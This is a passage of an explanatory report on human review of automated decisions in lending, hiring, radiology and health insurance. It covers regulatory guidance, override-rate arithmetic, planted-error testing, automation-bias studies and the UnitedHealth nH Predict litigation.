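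The draft also calls for different reviews for different complaints. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that he won't pay. The software counted several violations of his rental agreement, but an investigation had cleared him of some of them. The software can't take the investigation into account, so running it again would be pointless and the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. In another example, the tenant's data is correct and he has always paid on time, which suggests that the software has malfunctioned. The reviewer must have the software examined, and if the company can't fix it, she must decide the case afresh.

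### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS has turned much of this into practical advice in its 2025 paper and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It wrote the checklist for EU institutions and doesn't offer it as a test of legal compliance, but most of its items would suit a lender or employer.

#### Information on screen

The checklist recommends giving reviewers a confidence score and a plain-language account of the reasons for each output. Both help, but a loan officer can't easily judge whether a predicted risk of 0.22 should have been 0.17. She can much more easily notice that the income on a payslip doesn't match the figure in the system, or that the late payments belong to someone with a different date of birth. The screen should therefore show the source documents next to the figures the model used. This would also help a lender meet Colorado's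 requirement to consider primary evidence.

Explanations can mislead reviewers as well as applicants. The EDPS warns that explanations describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal that the system is unsuited to an unusual one. In an experiment it cites, clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

A company can also hide the system's output until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This takes longer, but it keeps her from simply copying the system's recommendation when she forms that view. The company can then track how often the output changed her mind, which it couldn't learn from a log of final decisions.

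#### Training with known errors

Reviewers need to see how the system fails. The EDPS recommends exercises based on real failures and cites research suggesting that these reduce automation bias. A lender could collect files in which the credit bureau had merged two people's records, mix them with sound ones, and have new officers work through the set. It should update the exercises whenever it changes the model, since the changed model may fail in different ways. The checklist also suggests periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system's help, which would show whether they can still assess a file themselves.

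#### Protection for those who disagree

Reviewers who have formal authority may still be reluctant to use it. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, Robodebt, to detect overpayments by comparing tax data with people's reported income. Staff were supposed to validate the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

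DLA Piper points out that reviewers face a less obvious pressure when disagreeing with a system takes more justification than agreeing with it. If a loan officer can accept a refusal with one click but has to write three paragraphs to reverse it, she will tend to accept it when she is busy. A lender could ask for a short reason in both cases and stop ranking officers by the number of files they close.

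The EDPS adds that after a failure, a company should look for causes such as bad procedures or too many alerts before it blames the reviewer. Reviewers who expect to take the blame for every mistake might override sound outputs to protect themselves.

#### Logs, escalation and the power to suspend

The checklist recommends logging every override and analysing the results. Colorado's August draft would require a fuller record of each review on appeal, including who conducted it, when, what evidence was available, and why the reviewer confirmed or changed the decision. If the log contains repeated corrections to the same field, the lender's data probably has a fault, and the lender should look for people it refused before anyone noticed the fault.

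Companies also need a procedure for disagreements, either between two reviewers or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS suggests two reviewers. One can check the other's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions require the same number of people but are better at exposing mistakes, because the first reviewer's answer can't influence the second reviewer.

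Some problems affect too many files to correct one at a time. An officer who sees ten applicants in an hour with their income listed as zero should be able to stop the system without fear of reprisal. The checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority. DLA Piper advises companies to decide in advance who can pause a system and how quickly. Our lender's software refuses 2,800 people a day, so it could refuse thousands more on bad data if officers have to wait for the next day's management meeting.

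### The time available for each case

The lender in our example has six officers for its 1,200 referrals. If each spends seven hours a day on reviews, they have 6 × 7 × 60 = 2,520 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per case. In that time an officer has to open the file, read the reasons for the score, check the documents, decide and record why. She might manage this for an applicant with one payslip and a short credit history, but is unlikely to for someone self-employed with three bank accounts.

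If a proper review takes 12 minutes on average, an officer can complete 35 a day and the team can complete 210. To review all 1,200 cases properly, the lender would need 35 officers. Having two officers decide each case separately would double that number. If the lender kept its present staff, each officer would have just over a minute per case.

A lender that won't hire more officers can narrow the band of scores it refers. If it refers only 210 cases, the officers have enough time for each, but the software decides the other 990. Some of those applicants are approved quickly, while others lose the chance to have an officer look at their file. Narrowing the band is more honest than giving each applicant two minutes of an officer's attention and calling it human review. In the EU, the lender would have to treat the new automated refusals as decisions under Article 22, so a refused applicant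 could at least demand human intervention afterwards.

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and advises against giving reviewers other tasks at the same time. A limit is useful only if the lender knows how long a good review takes. The lender could test this by giving reviewers files with known errors and measuring how many they catch at different speeds. Without such a test, managers are likely to set the limit by dividing the day's cases by the number of staff they already have.

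### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate is the share of automated outputs that reviewers change. Companies can calculate it easily from their logs, and the EDPS checklist lists it among possible performance measures. But as DLA Piper notes, a rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much.

Suppose the lender's software attaches a recommendation to each of the 1,200 referred cases, and officers change 12 of them, an override rate of 1%. At least two very different situations could produce this figure:

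| | Good model, attentive officers | Poor model, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | About 13 | 120 |
| Share that officers correct | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Errors that remain | About 1 | 108 |

The general relationship is:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers fix, and f is the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake. The lender knows the override rate but not e, d or f. All 12 overrides could be mistakes, since officers who changed 1% of correct recommendations and no wrong ones would produce the same number.

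The lender can estimate d by planting cases with known mistakes among the real ones. If officers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the left-hand column is the more likely explanation. If they catch five, the lender has a serious problem. The lender can estimate f in the same way, by planting cases in which the recommendation is known to be right. It can then work out roughly how often its model is wrong: e = (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f).

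Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff are screening and immediately shows them whether they spotted or missed each one. The EDPS (2025) recommends the technique because people pay less attention when real errors are rare. Under its checklist, planted errors must not harm anyone or make reviewers perform worse, so a lender should use invented applicants and remove them before any letters go out.

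The estimate depends on which errors are planted. Officers may catch an income with an extra zero but miss a credit file that combines two people's records, so a test made up of obvious mistakes will overstate how many errors they catch. Fifty cases are enough to distinguish a team that catches 90% of errors from one that catches 10%, but not from one that catches 85%.

Lending also involves judgement, and many borderline applicants have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the same difficulty in proving automation bias in general, and add that a single decision can't establish it. Planted errors are therefore best for testing whether officers catch factual mistakes, and much less useful for testing whether they give too much weight to a score when the facts are right.

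High override rates are ambiguous too. Possible causes, according to DLA Piper, include a poorly calibrated system, a task too complex for it, inadequate training and a confusing screen. The EDPS thinks a system that needs frequent correction shouldn't be in use. That is too strict for referred cases, because the lender has deliberately picked the applicants whose predictions are least certain. Frequent overrides in those cases may show that the referral band is in the right place, but frequent reversals of automatic refusals would be alarming.

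A company can learn more by comparing reviewers' override rates than from one overall rate. If one reviewer overrides the system in 8% of cases and another, handling similar cases, never does, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. It is reasonable to suspect from this rate that police defer to the system too readily, but the rate doesn't show whether the 5% they changed were the ones that needed changing.

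### Colorado's limit on cost

Colorado entitles people to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that Article 22 of the GDPR does not have. The bill does not define the phrase, but the August draft lists factors to weigh, including the harm, whether it can be reversed, the company's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. Under the draft, the company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. Review would be presumed reasonable if the decision denied someone a basic need, such as housing, in a severe and irreversible way.

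There is a good case for some limit, because a landlord with two employees may have nobody who is both qualified and independent of the original decision. The cost argument is much weaker for large companies, because they have to review only the cases of people who ask. If 2% of our lender's 2,800 automatically refused applicants asked each day, it would have 56 reviews a day. At 12 minutes each, these would take about 11 hours, which two officers could manage.

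The draft's treatment of small decisions is more worrying. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card at the till, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. The draft states that the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. But if her score wrongly reflected someone else's debts, the refusal would be wrong even though the software worked properly. This review also does not seem to satisfy a statute that requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence.

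The customer could get a fuller review by explaining that the debts aren't hers, because the draft would require the reviewer to consider the circumstances she describes. But she would first have to discover the mistake, so her right to review depends heavily on how well the company explained its decision.

Delay also makes the right less useful. The company would have 45 days to complete the review, and would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime only "where possible". That may be soon enough for a store card, but a flat or a job will often have gone to someone else by then.

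### Review that exists only on paper

The most serious objection to these tests is that a company can meet them on paper. It can appoint a reviewer, put her authority in a job description, train her and give her an override button, but then assign her 200 cases a day, too many to review properly. DLA Piper warns that human review can become "an evidentiary label" when the internal process treats the system's recommendation as the default.

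Business groups have asked Colorado to accept much of this documentation as proof. In an earlier round of comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that regulators should ask whether a reviewer can override a system, not whether she routinely does. It said companies could show meaningful involvement through documented procedures, override functions and training programmes. The Chamber is right that frequent agreement doesn't prove a reviewer is inattentive, as the example with 12 overrides shows. But the procedures and training would look the same in both columns of that table, so they don't prove that she is paying attention.

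Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber in October, also objected that the revised draft's rules on human review go further than the statute, which he describes as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. His description omits half of the definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and avoid defaulting to it. These requirements are the hardest to meet just by writing a job description.

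Crenshaw argues more convincingly that the October draft removes a reason to pay for human review, because it presumes that a decision matching the system's output was influenced by it, even if a person reviewed the case. A company with careful reviewers can rebut the presumption, but it has to keep the evidence. California creates the opposite problem. A company that passes the state's three-part test avoids the rules on notices, opt-outs and appeals, so an employer has a strong reason to claim that its recruiters analyse every ranking. Rejected applicants may never learn that they were ranked.

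Records of what reviewers did are harder to fake than policies. Colorado's August draft would require timestamps, so an investigator could see that an officer had spent 40 seconds on a file. It would also require reasons specific to the person's evidence, so that a reviewer couldn't paste in a description of how the system works. But an officer can leave a file open while doing something else, and can use a language model to write a specific-sounding reason in seconds. Testing whether reviewers catch errors planted in files would provide better evidence, because a reviewer can't find a mistake without looking for it. None of the four laws expressly requires companies to run such tests.

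## How well human reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who can correct a model's mistakes can also overturn its good decisions, so review improves the results only if it fixes more cases than it makes worse.

### The break-even point

Suppose a lender's model decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Loan officers review every case. They correct 30% of the errors, or 150 cases, but wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, or 190 cases. The review therefore increases the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 540.

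With e, d and f as in the formula for the override rate (here 5%, 30% and 2%), review reduces the number of errors when:

e × d > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as d ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

When 5% of outputs are wrong, there are 19 correct outputs for every error. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors that reviewers fix is more than 19 times the share of correct outputs they overturn. The officers fix 30% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct outputs, a ratio of 15, so their review adds more errors than it removes. To break even, they would have to fix 38% of the errors, or overturn no more than about 1.6% of the correct outputs.

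| Model's error rate | Break-even ratio of d to f | Share of correct outputs that reviewers can overturn and still break even, if they fix 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 30% |

The same officers would therefore improve a poor model's decisions but worsen a good model's. A lender that replaces its model with a better one should check whether its reviewers still help.

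Review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. Our officers override 340 cases and are right in 150 of them, or 44%. A lender can estimate this share without knowing how often the model is wrong, by having someone else re-examine a sample of overrides. The sample won't show how many errors the officers missed, so planted errors are still useful for measuring that.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the lender thought each repaired case mattered more than 1.27 times as much as each spoiled one (190 ÷ 150), the officers' review would be worthwhile. In medicine, the difference in how much mistakes matter can be much larger, because missing a dangerous illness is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

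### The European Commission's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring and lending decisions.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. As a stand-in for borrowing, they received money, saw it triple and decided how much to give back. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if the chosen applicant had added up more sets or returned more money.

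About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

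The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting either model's recommendations, so overriding them generally lowered performance by the experiment's measure.

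The AI's advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model did not favour women, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led its users to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as strongly with AI as without it.

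The published paper concludes that overseers showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. The Commission's short account, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), instead emphasises that they were just as likely to follow either kind of model, which a reader could take to mean that they accepted whatever the software recommended. Both accounts fit the data, because advice that people usually ignore can still change a few choices in every hundred, all in the same direction.

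The experiment tests influence better than skill, because adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job and the professionals couldn't interview anyone or check a document. In interviews afterwards, they said they wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. This suggests that an employer can't count on its recruiters to resist a bias it has built into its own system.

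### Biased shortlists

*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found that American participants followed AI recommendations far more closely. The researchers recruited 528 people online, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring, and analysed 1,526 shortlisting decisions. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified: two White men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

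The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs, and in the severe version the AI recommended candidates of only one race. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
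|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. Lead author Kyra Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Participants showed little resistance even to severe bias, which was easy to see. Those who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants' probability of choosing mostly White candidates fell by about 45 percentage points.

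However, the experiment's design made it easy to go along with the AI. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of four equally good people. In the severe version, anyone who accepted both of the AI's recommendations and added one more person automatically had a majority of the favoured race, with no loss in quality. The experiment therefore shows that people don't correct for a biased shortlist, but not that they would choose a worse candidate because an AI recommended him.

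This probably also explains much of the difference from the Commission's experiment. The European professionals could see that applicants differed in education, age and income, and had their own views on which of these mattered. The American participants had to choose between four similar CVs with almost nothing to go on except the recommendation. Each also made only four decisions, too few to notice a moderate bias.

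Recruiters in Denmark did better, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). The paper studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them before searching the CV database, or search without them.

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. The ratio was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the recommendations and 0.854 for those who used them. The paper's text gives the difference between these two groups as 0.063, but the averages it reports differ by 0.041.

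The recruiters who used the recommendations improved on them in two ways. The people they contacted from the software's list had a ratio of 0.791, well above that of the software's top candidates. Those they then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. The ratio also rose with the attention they gave each candidate, from 0.734 for CVs they saw in the results to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for people they contacted.

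Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, ages and gender from its recruiters, which may be why they reduced the software's bias while the Commission's participants added their own. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies with and without recommendations may have differed from the start. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the recruiters contacted the right people, since Jobindex doesn't know who got hired.

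### Radiologists and blood clots

Some of the best evidence that human reviewers can help comes from hospitals. Many use AI to flag pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, on chest scans. Goldberg-Stein and colleagues compared one such tool with radiologists' diagnoses on 32,501 scans. The two disagreed on 708 (2.18%), according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covers an early presentation of the results.

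Specialists in chest imaging then reviewed the disagreements. DOTmed, a medical trade publication, reports that in the later results they sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases, compared with 77% in the early presentation. Both figures are far above 50%, the point at which the radiologists would have done no better than the tool. The original radiologists were right in 85.6% of the cases where only the tool had flagged a clot, and in 89.8% of those where only they had found one.

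The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes these disagreements as overrides and treats them as evidence for human judgement in AI governance generally. This evidence applies less well to other kinds of review, because a radiologist examines the scan herself and makes her own diagnosis, while a loan officer with two minutes per case may see little more than a score. The specialists also reviewed only the disagreements, so they would not have found any clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

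Radiologists aren't always more accurate than the software, either. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared another tool with the original reports on 3,316 patients. The tool missed 23 clots and raised 2 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 60 and raised 9. By these counts, the radiologists were right in 25 of 94 disagreements, or about 27%. If radiologists had overruled the tool every time they disagreed with it, the hospital would have had more errors than the tool made alone.

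People and software can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, the tool made 43 errors, radiologists working alone made 29, and radiologists using the tool made 7. Most of the tool's errors were false alarms (36 of 43), while most of the radiologists' errors were missed clots (17 of 29).

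*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found a similar pattern for bleeding in the brain. The AI detected all 12 bleeds that radiologists had missed, and radiologists detected all 45 that the AI had missed. But the AI raised false alarms on 12.65% of healthy scans, compared with 0.17% for radiologists, so a hospital would need someone to check many alerts to catch those 12 bleeds.

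#### How reviewers change over time

Reviewers may become less willing to disagree as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from before and after an American hospital system introduced a clot detector. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the detector flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off.

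This could be automation bias, but the radiologists might also have learned from experience that the detector was usually right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability may discourage people from rejecting an alert. Their data can't separate these explanations, because no independent expert checked whether the radiologists or the detector was right. Death rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the detector, even though the average radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month. That is mildly reassuring, but a few extra missed clots would hardly show up in the death rate of tens of thousands of patients.

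Follow-up scans provide only a little more evidence. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the detector hadn't flagged. In 54% of these cases, a radiologist and the detector agreed that the later scan showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but in other cases the clot may have gone because doctors treated it with blood thinners.

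The averages also hide large differences between radiologists. After five years, some still rejected half of the clots the detector flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who disagreed most often weren't necessarily the most careful. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of the alerts by hovering over the highlighted image agreed with the detector 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who inspected very few alerts, who probably ignored the detector, and among those who inspected nearly half, who probably scrutinised it.

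### Whether expertise protects against automation bias

Some studies support the view that experts resist bad advice better than novices, at least on realistic tasks where they can judge the evidence for themselves. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies and found that those involving experts in the relevant field gave conflicting results on whether the experts showed automation bias.

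Experience alone appears to do little to stop reviewers from relying too much on AI. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who had hired people before followed the AI much as the others did. Radiologists' years since medical school had no clear relationship with how often they rejected the clot detector's alerts. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel," meaning that people stop making an effort once they trust a system to do the work.

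The information reviewers can see may matter more than their years of experience. A radiologist has the whole scan and can reach a diagnosis without the software. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. An experienced loan officer who sees only a score and four reasons can't use her experience that way, so hiring senior reviewers may not be enough to catch errors.

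### Whether explanations help reviewers

There is only weak evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they can see why the model reached its result. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

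A good model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in older patients. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but most clinicians didn't take this as a warning.

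Non-medical experiments have found similar problems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify product reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. That would raise d ÷ f only if the rate at which people overturned good outputs fell by a larger proportion than the rate at which they fixed bad ones.

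In the Commission's experiment, all the professionals who had help from AI also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what difference the explanations made. But the explanations weren't enough to prevent discrimination. The screen for the generic model displayed a better grade for being male, and the professionals' choices still shifted towards men.

Wilson and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and others suggesting that explanations are more useful when a task is hard, presumably because checking the answer from scratch would take too long. But Ziadeh and Knoche found contradictory results for nearly every type of explanation. For example, some researchers found that counterfactual explanations made people spend longer considering a recommendation, while others found that they only added to mental workload. A company that wants its reviewers to see explanations should therefore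 plant errors and test whether reviewers catch more of them with the explanation on screen than without it.

### Reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong

A company can make human review more likely to reduce errors by choosing cases where errors are more common. Suppose the lender in the first example can pick out 1,000 of its 10,000 cases that contain 300 of the 500 errors. The error rate in this group is 30%, so the break-even ratio falls from 19 to 2.3. The same officers, with the same ratio of 15, now fix 90 errors and introduce 14. The lender ends up with 76 fewer errors, whereas reviewing all 10,000 cases added 40.

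Those cases are hard to find. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method for finding people whom a hiring system has rejected because of sex, race or age. The software scores each applicant twice, once with the real data and once with these characteristics changed to those of the most favoured group. It then ranks the decisions by how much the score changed, and people review those with the largest changes first. In one example, a rejected applicant's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough for her to advance.

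Barach tested the method on 14,653 census records. About 0.90% were "harmed" decisions, meaning rejections that the change would reverse. Reviewing the top 5% of the ranking caught 55% of these decisions. Reviewing a random 5% of the records, or selecting people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group, caught about 6%.

Most of that gain comes from the top of the ranking. The first 1% of records, about 147, contained half of the harmed people, or about 66. Nearly half the cases in this group were therefore errors, so reviewers would help even if they weren't very accurate. But the next 4% of records contained only another 5% of the harmed people, hardly more than a random selection would. To find 80% of the harmed people, a company would have to review 34% of all decisions, and to find 90% it would have to review 54%.

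The data are also very different from real hiring data. The census records contain no job applications, so Barach counted people with incomes above $50,000 as selected. His second test used criminal risk assessments. He trained the models himself and gave them people's sex, race and age directly. An employer that found its own model using sex in this way should remove that input before hiring anyone to review the results.

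The method also counts a decision as an error only if changing the listed characteristics would reverse it, a test that uses almost the same calculation as the ranking. It would therefore miss an applicant whom the software rejected because it misread her CV or because of a characteristic nobody had listed. Correcting every flagged decision raised women's selection rate only from 8% to 45% of men's, because other inputs, such as education and working hours, were related to sex. The figures measure how many harmed people would reach a reviewer. Because no human reviewers took part, the figures don't measure how many of those people a reviewer would help.

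A simpler approach is to review the decisions closest to the cut-off, as lenders do when they refer borderline applicants to an officer. Barach compared this with his own method by measuring how often each ranked a decision that the characteristics had changed above one that they hadn't. His method did so 96% of the time, and ranking by closeness to the cut-off did so 88% of the time. An employer without data on applicants' race could therefore get part of the benefit by reviewing borderline decisions.

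Disagreements between a human reviewer and an AI can also help reveal errors. A hospital can have a radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, then ask a second radiologist to settle the cases where they differ. In the study by Goldberg-Stein and colleagues, a second radiologist would have had to read about 2% of scans, and could have corrected mistakes by either the first radiologist or the AI. This arrangement would be less attractive for the brain scans, because the AI's many false alarms would produce far more disagreements.

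### Deciding before seeing the output

A human's reading works as a check on an AI's only if the two are independent, so the reviewer has to form her view before she sees the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing explanations did.

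Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that lets its staff choose the design they like best may get worse decisions. To limit the extra time, a lender could pick a sample of cases in which loan officers decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and compare the results with those of its usual process.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't guarantee a good final decision, because they still have to decide how much weight to give the AI when it disagrees with them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight. People who have already committed to an answer may be even more reluctant to change it, so a company should measure how often reviewers wrongly stick to their first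 answer and how often they wrongly abandon it.

### Feedback and training

Reviewers can hardly learn how much to trust a model if nobody tells them when they were right. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained about this lack of feedback, and the EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

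There is some evidence from field studies that people learn with experience. At Jobindex, recruiters who used the recommendations came to contact men and women more equally over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters had learned the software's strengths and weaknesses. However, the software's top recommendations also became more balanced without any retraining, so part of the change may have come from a shift in who was adding CVs to the database.

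Warning reviewers about their own biases has produced less convincing results. Before choosing candidates, half the participants in a study by Wilson and colleagues took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those participants appeared about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on such a test to counteract a biased system.

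Feedback is also hard to get for some of the decisions that most need it. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, whereas a hospital can compare a diagnosis with a later scan. The employer can still tell a recruiter which planted errors she missed, or how often she disagreed with a colleague who read the same CVs without the AI's ranking.

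## Human review of health insurance denials

In most of those studies, reviewers were free to disagree with the software. American patients have sued two large health insurers over denials, alleging that reviewers either weren't free to disagree or never opened the file. Both insurers reject the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

### How an insurer decides what is necessary

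A health insurer pays for care only if the plan covers it and the patient medically needs it. The insurer can check this before treatment (prior authorisation), while the patient is in a facility (continued stay review) or when the bill arrives.

For example, a woman breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to a skilled nursing facility for therapy. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers her stay only if she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. If home therapy three times a week would be enough, she no longer qualifies. How long similar patients usually stay is not part of this statutory test.

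Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer saves money when a member's stay in a care facility ends early.

Insurers can use software at any of the three points. During a stay, a predictive tool can estimate when the woman will be ready to leave. After treatment, a matching rule can check whether the insurer pays for the billed procedure given the diagnosis on the bill. Both tools can help a clinician decide which cases to look at, but someone still has to judge whether the patient needs the care.

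### What nH Predict does

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for stays in skilled nursing facilities. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an account by a critic of the industry. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how much therapy and help she will need, and whether she might have to go back to hospital.

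UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the procedure, relying on statements by the company's own staff. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review continuing stays. Coordinators can extend coverage but can't refuse it. If they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. UnitedHealth maintains that the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage.

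Even on this account, the prediction can affect who loses coverage, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review a stay. Suppose two patients each need 30 days, but the tool predicts 14 for the first and 28 for the second. The coordinator reviews each stay on the predicted day and weekly after that, so the first patient faces reviews on days 14, 21 and 28, and the second only on day 28. If each review carries a 5% risk of a wrongful refusal, the first patient's risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for the second. This difference arises even though no doctor sees the prediction. UnitedHealth stresses that coordinators use their clinical judgement to make the final choice of dates, which would weaken the effect if they often depart from the tool's estimate.

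### What the patients allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in November 2023. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that Lokken's records show the fractures, that someone appealed for him, and that it didn't cover his care after the refusal, but it denies any liability.

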